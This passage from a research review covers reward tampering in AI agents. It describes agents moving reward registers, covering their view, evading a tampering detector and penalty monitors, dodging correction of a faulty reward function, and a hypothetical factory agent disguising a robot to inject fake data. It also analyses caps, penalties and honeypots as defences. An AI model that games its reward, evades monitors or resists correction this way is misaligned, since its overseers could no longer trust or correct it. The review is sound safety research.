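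The baseline agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often an agent that is good at collecting apples disturbs them by accident.

### The agent that took the blocks

The reward learner went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples. Its objective favours this because it maximises the discounted sum of all future readings, and a displaced base block raises every one of them. If 200 steps remain, moving the base block by 10 adds 2,000 to the readings before discounting, whereas the baseline agent earned about 15 from apples in a whole episode. Taking the large apple would lower the reward learner's total, because it ends the episode and cuts off the false readings.

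Uesato and colleagues estimate that tampering made the observed returns roughly 300 times larger than normal. They suspect that returns this large also made training unstable. The tampering rate varied by 20% between three runs of the reward learner, but by less than 3% between runs of the other agents. In Seek-Avoid, a simpler task where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, the reward learner tampered in 68% of episodes and earned 1.6 points, compared with 14.1 for the baseline.

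Random movements early in training often knock the blocks and make the readings jump, so the agent could learn to tamper without foreseeing anything. Kumar and colleagues found that in some experiments agents never learned to tamper because the registers were too far from the apples, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The 78% rate therefore comes from a layout in which the agent was likely to run into the blocks.

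Penalties for tampering did not stop the reward learner either. Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. But a new agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of moving one a long way. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. This method took longer to learn than plain tampering, but an agent can probably find it by trial and error, because each gentler way of moving the blocks would keep more of the reward and incur less of the penalty.

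### The agent that copied

The imitation learner also reads a number from the register, but the number stands for an action that a skilled demonstrator would take, and training makes that action more likely. A higher number is therefore no better than a lower one, and moving a block would only give the agent wrong instructions.

Kumar and colleagues describe an imitation learner that took its demonstrations from the blocks, gathered apples much as the demonstrator did, and left the registers alone. They point out that it could in theory tamper by freezing the register at a constant value, which would make the demonstrator seem to repeat a single action that is very easy to copy. They did not observe this, and they doubt that the training update would push an agent towards it, because each update only fits the action to the demonstration already received.

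The 8% tampering rate in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because those agents received demonstrations through a secure channel and could not have corrupted them. When Uesato and colleagues sent the demonstrations through the blocks, one version of the imitation learner earned about half as much and another about a quarter as much. They attribute the drop mainly to accidents. Knocking a base block shifts every later reading by the same amount, which turns the code for one action into the code for another. The same shift does no lasting harm to an agent that compares scores, because it raises them all equally. Imitation removed the reason to tamper with the blocks but made the agent more vulnerable to accidental corruption.

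### The agent that tampered in passing

The value-advice learner gets a score for each action, which estimates how much true reward the action will eventually lead to. The advice came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards. Because the score already accounts for the future, the learner doesn't add up scores over time. At each step it tries to pick the action with the highest observed score, which is

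advice for the action + expected corruption of the next reading

Far from the blocks, no action can change the next reading, so the corruption is the same for every action and the agent follows the advice, which leads it to the apples. Next to a block, grabbing it might raise the next reading by 5, while the advice might differ by 0.5 between a good move and a bad one, so the agent grabs the block. If the block is three steps away, walking towards it would raise only a later reading, which the agent doesn't count, so it has no reason to go there.

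The agents' behavior was consistent with this reasoning. They collected apples until their route brought them next to a register, then picked it up and carried or threw it. In one recorded episode, the agent threw the register and returned to the apples. This is why the value-advice learners tampered much less than the reward learner and still earned most of the available points.

How well this works depends on the layout of the world. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small abstract worlds with ten states each, in which the corruption depended on the state and was larger than the rewards. A way to tamper was usually one action away. The value-advice learner reached at least 80% of its adviser's true return in only 35% of these worlds. In Seek-Avoid, value-advice learners tampered in only 1% of episodes, no more often than the baseline. But the researchers had trained that adviser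 to avoid tampering, so the low rate may be due to its advice.

### A snake on drugs

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) treats wireheading as a form of addiction. It builds on neuroscientist David Redish's 2004 model of drug use, in which the brain learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. This difference normally shrinks to zero as predictions improve. In the model, cocaine produces a surge that no prediction can cancel, so the value of taking the drug keeps rising.

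Behzadan and colleagues used the game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats seeds, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Growth makes the game harder. Each seed gives a reward of r and makes the snake one cell longer. They added a "drug" that gives k times that reward and makes the snake u cells longer.

They count an agent as addicted if it chooses the drug although the drug leaves it in a worse position. Let V be the value of the snake's position after eating a seed, let V/l be the lower value after eating a drug, with l greater than 1, and let γ be the discount factor. The agent prefers the drug if

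kr + γV/l > r + γV

On an n × n board, a snake that starts with length L₀ can eat at most n² − L₀ seeds, so V can't exceed r(n² − L₀). Putting in this maximum gives a condition that guarantees a preference for the drug:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

A further condition, k < u, makes eating drugs worse in the long run, because a board filled that way yields less reward than one filled by eating seeds.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 board, a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. A seed was worth 20 points. The agent was a simple Q-learner, a value learner that keeps its estimates in a table. Behzadan and colleagues trained it 20 times in each of three settings and then ran 100 tests:

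| Setting | Reward for a drug | Growth from a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 cells |
| k = 1.5, u = 4 | 30 | 4 cells |
| k = 6, u = 8 | 120 | 8 cells |

The baseline agents scored highest. In both settings with an active drug, scores levelled off early. The agents in these settings ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents got stuck in a mediocre policy and that more exploration might fix it.

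Behzadan and colleagues chose k = 6 and u = 8 to meet both conditions, but these values fail the main one. With k = 6, the left side is 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6, but it must exceed 64 − 4 = 60. The condition would hold only if n were not squared. Meeting it requires a k above 55 and a still larger u, so a single drug would stretch the snake from 4 cells to at least 60 on a board of 64. The experiment therefore never tested the formula, though addiction could still occur at k = 6 because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

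The results also have a simpler explanation. The board always displays one seed and one drug at random positions, so an agent that eats whichever is nearer will eat about as many of each. Drugs were harmless in the baseline, but in the other settings each drug eaten made the game harder, which could lower the scores without any addiction. No setting had the drug make the snake longer without giving a reward.

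With k = 6, taking the drug may even be the right choice for an agent trained to maximize discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, an endless supply of one seed every five moves, starting now, is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 49 points. One drug gives 120 points immediately, so taking it would be better even if the agent died on the next move. The agent's behaviour looks compulsive only because Behzadan and colleagues trained it on discounted reward but judged it by the undiscounted total.

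Like the boat in CoastRunners, the snake leaves its reward channel intact. Behzadan and colleagues define wireheading more broadly than tampering with that channel, as pursuing reward in ways that conflict with the system's long-term objectives. Their agent also lacks the central feature of Redish's model, because a Q-learner can accurately predict a fixed reward of 120. The study shows a short-sighted learner taking a large immediate reward, which matters for designers but is weak evidence about tampering.

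### Tomatoes and a bucket

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already built a task with real input tampering in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. On a small grid, an agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their tiles. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so about half need water again after 23 steps. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. When the agent stands on a tile that represents putting a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

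Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient learner, and Rainbow, a value learner. Each was a small neural network trained for a million steps, or about 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. The researchers ran each learner 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

Both agents learned to alter their view instead of watering, so they got high observed rewards but did badly on the hidden true score. Leike and colleagues plot these results as curves, from which Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, infer a maximum observed reward of about 55 and a maximum hidden score of about 15. Tampering could therefore earn between three and four times as much as perfect watering.

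The agent can easily discover the bucket by accident, without understanding what it does. Rainbow starts by moving entirely at random and reduces its random moves to 1% over 900,000 steps, so it has many chances to step on the bucket's tile early in training. Stepping on the tile raises the reward immediately, and staying there keeps the reward at its maximum.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the agent can't tell from its observed reward whether the bucket is cheating, since the tile might be a clever solution such as a sprinkler that waters every plant. They answer that designers will face the same problem outside the simulation, where rewards often fail to capture what they want, and that an agent may have other ways to infer their intentions. Kumar and colleagues partly agree with the objection. In the tomato garden, the reward comes with the environment, so it's unclear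 how an agent trained to maximise one score should learn to maximise another. REALab lets the agent's designer choose a different kind of feedback, which makes success possible and explains why the imitation and value-advice learners could do better.

### Did the size of the reward matter?

| | REALab | Snake | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on offer | Observed returns about 300 times normal | 1.5 or 6 times the reward for a seed | Between three and four times the best honest score |
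| What the agent had to do | Move a block | Move onto a tile | Move onto a tile and stay there |
| How it found out | By disturbing blocks while exploring | By random moves | By random moves |
| Did it corrupt the reward channel? | Yes | No | Yes, by changing its view |

Agents tampered even when the reward for it was not huge. The tomato learners tampered for a modest gain, and A2C did so even though Leike and colleagues had divided its rewards by the largest one available in a single step. How easily the agent could discover how to tamper seems to have mattered more. In REALab, a fake return hundreds of times larger than the honest one had no effect when the blocks were too far away for the agent to learn about them.

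This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also used different worlds, algorithms and amounts of training. They don't test Holtman's scenario, in which an agent tampers despite a low chance of success. The bucket always worked, and a reward learner that reached the blocks could keep moving them. If failed tampering earned nothing, a planning agent would need a chance of success above about 27% to choose the bucket, but only about 0.3% to choose the blocks.

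### What later experiments changed

Later studies support the finding that learners tamper when doing so is easy and increases their reward. Heath's learning agent in Camera Dropbox usually tampered. *MONA* returned to the idea behind the value-advice learner, using a one-step horizon and an approval score.

Learning agents may tamper even when their objective favours solving the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), learners with an easy way to tamper solved a task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, even though solving the task was still the best policy. The reward learner's behaviour in REALab matched its objective, but Metoyer's result means that researchers can't assume this in general.

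Replacing the tomato garden's hand-written reward with one learned from people's preferences has not solved its problems either. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a learner inferred a reward function from 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs. The better run in each pair usually visited more tomatoes, so the learned function rewarded every step onto a tomato tile, whether or not the plant needed water. The agent trained on it stayed on a single tomato and did not need the bucket, because the reward function itself was already wrong.

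Language models may also depend less on accidental discovery, because they start with relevant knowledge. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the garden, some models with no training on the task scored higher on observed reward than on the hidden score.

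## Does capping the reward stop wireheading?

A cap on the reward stops a planning agent from gambling on tampering that will almost certainly fail, but not from tampering when success is likely or when it has little to lose by failing. Holtman therefore adds a penalty for breaking into the reward channel. Metoyer limited the total reward for learning agents to 0.75, and they still failed to learn a simple task when they had a button that produced the reward directly.

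### A ceiling on the paperclip count

Holtman changes one line of the paperclip agent's reward function. The agent no longer receives the count in its input register, but

R = min(M, count)

Here M is a high estimate of how many paperclips the agent could make per step, even if it drastically improved its methods. Holtman's example is M = 5,000. If the agent writes 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ into the register, its reward is still 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, no plan can return more than

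B = M / (1 − γ) = 5,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 500,000

An agent that makes 4,000 paperclips a step expects a total of 400,000 from honest work. If a failed attempt at tampering leaves it with nothing, tampering is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds 400,000 / 500,000, or 0.8. With a 32-bit register and no cap, that threshold was about one in a million.

The cap also makes slow tampering unattractive. If the agent has to stop making paperclips while it prepares, 23 steps of preparation are enough to make even tampering that is certain to succeed worse than honest work. With an uncapped 32-bit register, it would take nearly 1,400 steps. Holtman argues more generally that the cap shrinks the benefit of tampering while the amount of lost production stays the same. He expects this alone to be enough to stop tampering in some cases.

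The threshold of 0.8 depends heavily on what happens after a failure, though. If a failure goes unnoticed and the agent loses only one step of production, its return is still 396,000, and the threshold drops to 4,000 / 104,000, or about 4%.

| Cap per step | Threshold if a failure leaves the agent with nothing | Threshold if a failure costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Tampering never pays | Tampering never pays |
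| 5,000 | 80% | 3.8% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| None (32-bit register) | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 107 million |

Even in the right-hand column, the cap makes a very large difference. But a 4% chance of success is not very low, and an agent that can try tampering unnoticed and then go back to work would often have that chance.

### Choosing the ceiling

An agent with a cap of 4,000 has no reason to make its 4,001st paperclip, even though that cap looks ideal in the table. If the designers set the cap higher to leave room for improvement, the agent can also gain more by faking its reward. The right cap changes over time, too. If a machine breaks and honest production falls to 1,000 a step, a cap of 5,000 gives a threshold of only 20%, so the agent is most tempted to tamper when the factory is in trouble.

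Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, uses a looser rule for an agent that runs a car factory. The designers set the cap at twice the production rate they expect over the next few months. In both papers, the designers can later update the reward function through an input terminal. A planner could therefore also get a high reward by persuading people to upload a more generous function, so Holtman adds a balancing term intended to make the agent indifferent to updates.

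The effect of a cap also depends on where it is applied in the calculation. In the car factory, the agent's model describes each state by a set of probabilities, and the reward function caps the *average* count under those probabilities. Suppose the agent normally makes 4,000 units a step, the cap is 8,000, and the model gives a 1% chance that tampering has set a 32-bit register to its maximum. The average count is about 43 million, which the cap cuts to 8,000, so the tampering attempt earns twice as much as normal production. If the function caps each possible count before averaging, the same attempt earns only 80. The problem arises only if the model represents uncertainty about the tampering within a single predicted state, which a designer would have to check. The later formula, min(M, count), avoids the problem by capping the reading itself.

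Holtman also considers penalizing plans that make production very unpredictable. This would directly discourage gambles, since a plan with a 1% chance of an enormous count has a very wide spread of possible counts. But the agent would also gain by making the people around it more predictable, and Holtman warns that this pressure could become incompatible with human freedom or dignity.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had suggested capping the reward, but warned that a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The survey adds that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step, because a cap per step doesn't limit how many steps the agent gets. For example, if the paperclip agent faces a 1% chance at every step that people will switch it off for good, its expected return from honest work falls to about 201,000. If successful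 tampering would also let the agent prevent the shutdown, tampering would still return 500,000, and the threshold would fall from 80% to 40%.

### A penalty for breaking in

Holtman next puts a safety zone around the paperclip counter and another around the agent's computer. Sensors like those in a burglar alarm detect any object that enters either zone and send the agent a breach signal, which is 1 during a breach and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

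R = min(M, count) − β · B · breach

With β above 1, a detected breach that lasts a single step wipes out the most that any tampering plan could earn.

A clever agent might expect to get past the sensors. Holtman considers a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected and sets β to 200. The penalty for each step of a detected breach is then 200 × 500,000 = 100 million. The expected penalty is 1% of that, which is 1 million, or 2B. Successful tampering can bring in at most B, so the expected penalty outweighs the gain.

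In general, if the agent puts the chance of detection at d, the expected penalty exceeds B when β is greater than 1/d. This rule is cautious because it ignores the reward from honest work that the agent would give up. An agent that already expects 400,000 from honest work gains at most 100,000 by tampering. With β = 200, tampering would be worth trying only if the agent put the chance of detection below 0.1%.

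The penalty works only because the reward is capped first. Without the cap, a 32-bit register could return 430 billion, and a penalty of 100 million would barely matter.

In both papers, Holtman argues against choosing a gigantic β so that designers can stop worrying about detection, because natural disasters, human intruders and other events can also trigger the alarm. With β = 200, a one-in-25,000 chance of a one-step breach reduces the agent's reward by 4,000 per step on average, as much as it earns from all its paperclips. If the agent can lower that chance, it has good reason to divert resources from paperclips to defences. A much larger β would make it guard against even rarer accidents, which wastes money and could endanger innocent bystanders.

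Holtman's alternative for an agent that can fool the sensors is a honeypot, a third safety zone with a button inside. Pressing the button earns more than B, but the penalty for breaching the zone is larger than that reward and smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way past the sensors should use it on the honeypot first, and pressing the button then shuts the agent down. This works only if the agent has limited resources and does not try to disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, so Holtman relies on another part of his design to remove its reason to disable the mechanism.

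### The robot with pink polka dots

These calculations all use the agent's own predictions, which can be wrong. Holtman gives the example of a factory agent that considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and sending it into the building that houses the agent's computer to inject fake production data. The agent has never seen how the alarm responds to a polka-dotted robot, so its learning system has to guess. It wrongly predicts that the dots reduce the chance of triggering the penalty to 0.027% per step.

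At β = 200, a one-step visit would then have an expected penalty of only 27,000, well below the 100,000 that the paperclip agent could gain. In Holtman's story, the agent goes ahead. The radar detects the robot as soon as it enters, which should correct the prediction, but the correction comes too late. The tampering corrupts the agent's software, which sends faulty signals to the factory, and the factory explodes and kills several people.

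The penalty was large enough and the alarm worked, but the disaster still happened because the agent did not expect the alarm to go off. Holtman thinks such a chain of errors is unlikely because predicting that a radar will detect a robot looks easy compared with the predictions a self-driving car has to make. He also suggests engineers could estimate the risk by running the learning system in simulations of the building.

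He reassures readers that a commercially viable system would predict well on average, but average accuracy may be the wrong measure. The agent in the story scores every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and picks the best. If the model wrongly discounts the alarm for one sequence in a million, that error can give the sequence the highest score. Simulations would have to search for such sequences as thoroughly as the planner does.

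An agent can also tamper without a breach. Holtman encrypts the connection between the sensor and the computer and puts a safety zone at each end, but the agent could still stage a fake scene in front of the sensor from outside the zone. He calls this the main remaining weakness of the protected sensor. The cap still limits the reward for a fake scene, but the penalty does not apply, and the agent might lose only a little time if the scene fails to fool the sensor. This case therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where about a 4% chance of success is enough. Holtman proposes letting people close such loopholes through the input terminal as they find them.

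### Penalties that teach evasion

Holtman's rule for β resembles one from the economics of law enforcement, in which a penalty deters a crime if the expected punishment exceeds the gain. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the law enforcement rule to AI agents. A developer can make an agent's penalty as large as it likes, whereas a person can lose only so much, so even rare checks could deter an agent's misconduct. But this works only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance when the checks will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce the gain from misconduct or make concealment harder. A reward cap reduces the gain, so it remains useful even when the alarm fails.

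The chance of detection can also change as an agent trains. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average after penalties, optimisation can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around. More training can then make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

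In the paperclip factory, a β of 200 is more than enough while the agent has a 1% chance of getting caught, but not once the agent has practised enough to cut that chance below 0.1%. An agent in REALab similarly learned to evade the tampering detector. Baum expects better monitors to help but not to solve the problem, because each improvement gives the agent something new to evade. Separate safety training may not solve it either, since an agent that can recognise such training may learn to follow the rules only during it.

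Penalties appear to work much better when the monitor detects every instance of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model could cheat only by editing files, and comparing the files before and after revealed every edit. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already learned to cheat, with a flat penalty for each detected edit. The penalty kept cheating below 20% and preserved the model's honest performance. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two coding benchmarks outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. So the model learned more than to avoid one forbidden edit, though the results provide little evidence of how it would respond to a monitor it could fool.

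### A reward that cannot exceed 0.75

The calculations for the paperclip agent assume that it plans, so they might not hold for an agent that learns. Metoyer tested this with a reward modelled on bodily needs such as hunger, with the cap applied to the total.

The experiments used two small gridworld tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward close to 1 if the agent is quick and less if it is slow.

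On top of this, the agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need a little, while picking up the key and opening the door can bring the other two down to zero. Metoyer adds up the squares of the three needs to get the drive, D, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

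r = D(before) − D(after)

At the start, D = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key immediately removes the need to grasp and earns about 0.25. If that need then grows back, the reward is slightly negative at each step while it grows. Satisfying the need again only earns back the reward lost during that time.

This is why the reward has a ceiling. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

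All the drives in the middle cancel. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor γ, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

Every term subtracted from D₀ is zero or positive, so the ceiling is still 0.75. The proof covers any behaviour, including tampering, as long as the drive never becomes negative.

To give agents a way to tamper, Metoyer used the "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks. In some runs, it set all three needs to zero, so an agent that chose it on the first step immediately earned the full 0.75. Resetting the needs like this is a form of input tampering.

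An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. To test whether solving the task earned more, Metoyer took 200 layouts of each task, found the shortest solution to each, and replayed it with one or two resets added. The better of these routes returned at least 1.46 on every layout. In a simplified version of DoorKey that allowed an exact calculation, the best plan was to press reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Resetting added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the return, depending on how fast the needs grew.

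For an ideal planner, then, the ceiling did its job. It left a small reason to tamper, but no reason to abandon the task.

### What happened to the learners

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. In the DoorKey experiments, Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO normalised its advantages.

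| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the DoorKey rows, the agent solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, the agent succeeded in all 20 runs with the task reward alone, but it never learned the task when needs that it could reset were added.

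The same happened in DoorKey with normalisation on. Agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. The extra reward helped only when the agent had to pick up the key and open the door to earn it.

In the nine failures without the reset, the agents instead picked up the key repeatedly, which Metoyer calls farming. This is reward hacking without tampering, and it gave a lower return than solving the task would have. When the needs grew faster still, at 1/20 per step, farming agents had an average total return of −0.94, because the needs they neglected rose towards their maximum. Persistent farming did not appear in KeyCorridor, or in DoorKey with normalisation off.

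### Did the agents learn to tamper?

Every DoorKey agent with a reset pressed it more than five times per episode, but this is weak evidence that the agents had learned to tamper. Their episodes lasted more than 600 steps on average, and an agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps.

The share of steps the agents spent pressing is more informative. An agent choosing at random would press on 14% of steps. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed less often than that, on 6% or 10% of steps depending on normalisation. When the needs grew faster, they pressed more often, on 27% or 19%. The agents had therefore adjusted their pressing to the growth rate.

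Their overall behaviour stayed close to random. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy is, has a maximum of 1.946 with seven actions, and the typical agent with a reset scored between 1.84 and 1.94. These agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a safer description than saying it learned to tamper. The paper's title, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, also fits, because in replays the agents collected 93–96% of the maximum reward from their needs but less than half the total return of the best solutions.

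Metoyer suggests an explanation. A nearly random agent already presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the available 0.75 without learning anything. After that, the reward from the needs mostly trains it to time its presses. The reward for reaching the goal is rare by comparison, and when the algorithm normalises each batch of experience, the frequent rewards for relieving needs may outweigh it.

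The training records fit this explanation but don't test it. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. In 77 runs the agent reached the goal and later failed, but it had partly learned the task before declining in only seven of these. Most agents seem to have reached the goal by luck and never learned from it. The last part of the explanation is especially uncertain, because agents also failed with normalisation off. Those failures don't rule it out, since PPO without normalisation also could not learn DoorKey from the task reward alone.

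Another possible cause is the small bonus PPO gives for unpredictable behaviour to encourage exploration, which Metoyer kept the same throughout. An agent that already has most of the reward from its needs may have little incentive to behave less randomly, so a smaller bonus might change the result. Metoyer names the size of the bonus as the most important untested setting. The experiments also cover only two tasks and one learning algorithm.

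Metoyer wrote down predictions before training, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. From the third of five rounds on, Metoyer saved each set of predictions in a file with the scoring rules and recorded the file's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can check that the published files match the hashes, but they have to take Metoyer's word for when the files were written. Of 23 hypotheses, 14 held up. The nine that failed included a prediction that farming would spread to KeyCorridor. Metoyer calculated the returns of the best solutions only after the experiments, but the timing matters less here because those figures come from replaying known routes.

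### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer also charged the agent for each press. These runs used DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical episode length | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 can deter pressing even though the first press brings in 0.75. An agent that solves the task satisfies its needs to grasp and open along the way, so pressing adds very little overall. In the simplified version of DoorKey, an ideal planner stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The learners' results changed between 0.01 and 0.1, which is consistent with that figure, but Metoyer tested no penalties in between.

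The penalty may have worked on the learners simply by making random behaviour score badly. At 0.1 per press, a random agent that pressed 91 times would lose 9.1 in an episode, more than twelve times the most it could earn by meeting its needs. At 0.01 the same agent would lose 0.91, and agents that pressed less often could still end with a positive total. Metoyer had expected a less sharp change, predicting that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1.

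Both this penalty and Holtman's breach penalty take away reward for tampering, but Metoyer's agents lost reward on every press. If an agent faced the same penalty with only a 1% chance of detection, it would lose 0.001 per press on average, a tenth of the penalty at which 17 of 20 runs still failed. The designer would have to make the penalty a hundred times larger to restore the original average loss. Even then, a learner would receive the penalty only on the rare occasions when the monitor caught a press.

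## Which other designs remove the incentive to tamper?

A reward cap limits what an agent can gain by tampering. Four other designs aim to reduce the gain to zero by changing what the agent maximises or what it learns from. Each is supported by a mathematical argument, but the argument's assumptions may not hold in a real system. The papers that present these designs report neural-network tests of only one, decoupled approval. One version of it reduced tampering to the rate at which an agent with no incentive to tamper interferes with its sensors by accident.

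### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary planning agent expects each future reward to come from whatever reward function exists at the time, so it may be able to raise its total by changing that function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dealt with this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite their own code. His solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, is for the agent to score every imagined future with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

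R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₃; Θₖ) + …

Here each S is a future state of the world and Θₖ is the reward function at step k. An ordinary agent would score the first state with Θₖ₊₁, the second with Θₖ₊₂, and so on.

Suppose the reward function in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld initially gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, the reverse of what the designer wants. An ordinary planner can flip the −1 to +1 and earn 2 per step from one rock and one diamond. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function scores that outcome at 1 − 1 = 0, less than the 1 for bringing the rock alone, so it gains nothing by flipping the number.

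Everitt and colleagues check such reasoning with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and an arrow means that one thing can affect another. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. An ordinary agent has two kinds of path:

- action → state of the world → reward
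- action → next reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, not by tampering with the reward function. Scoring the future with the current reward function removes the diagram's arrow from the next reward function to the reward, so tampering with the next function no longer affects the reward. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible, not that the agent would gain from it.

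Deleting that arrow leaves a longer path. The next reward function also determines what the agent will do next, since by then the agent will be scoring its plans with it:

action → next reward function → next action → state of the world → reward

An agent that takes into account that its reward function may change has an incentive to preserve the current one. In the gridworld, it walks around the user to avoid having its faulty function corrected, so it collects rocks instead of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive too by having the agent plan as if it would use the current function at every later step, even though it may not. That agent doesn't touch the tiles or avoid the user, so the user corrects its function along the way and it collects diamonds.

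The good outcome depends partly on the layout. This agent is indifferent to correction, so it doesn't seek correction or avoid it. If the user stood away from its route, it would keep collecting rocks until the user came to it. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area only to push them out again after a correction.

Two related designs produce agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. If it knows that the feedback is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to the user's intentions, even when the agent has distorted that feedback. A counterfactual agent works out what its reward function would have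 become if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. Either agent might have a strong enough incentive to gain information that it would interrogate the user by force.

All of these arguments assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, changing it might be a way to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

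### False inputs need a separate fix

An agent that uses its current reward function can still gain reward by falsifying its inputs. If it covers its view with fake diamonds, the current function counts them just as a later one would. To address this, Everitt and colleagues turn to Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its current view, as in the cleaning robot example.

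To keep the agent from tampering with its beliefs, the design also has it evaluate the future with its current predictive model. The agent then gains nothing by installing a model that would produce more pleasant beliefs.

The reward function also has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would favour a dirty room when used with the second. The agent's beliefs also can't show whether it has done the task if its observations never do.

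Everitt and colleagues ran no experiments, and they call testing an important next step. Their design suits a planner that can apply an explicit reward function to imagined futures, which a simple policy-gradient learner never does.

### Treating reward as evidence

In value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter keep the reward signal, but the agent uses it as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which gives each state its true value. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate function and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

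This alone doesn't prevent tampering. After receiving a reward of r in some state, the agent rules out every candidate utility function that gives the state a different value, so it concludes that the state is worth r. Maximising expected utility then leads to the same choices as maximising reward.

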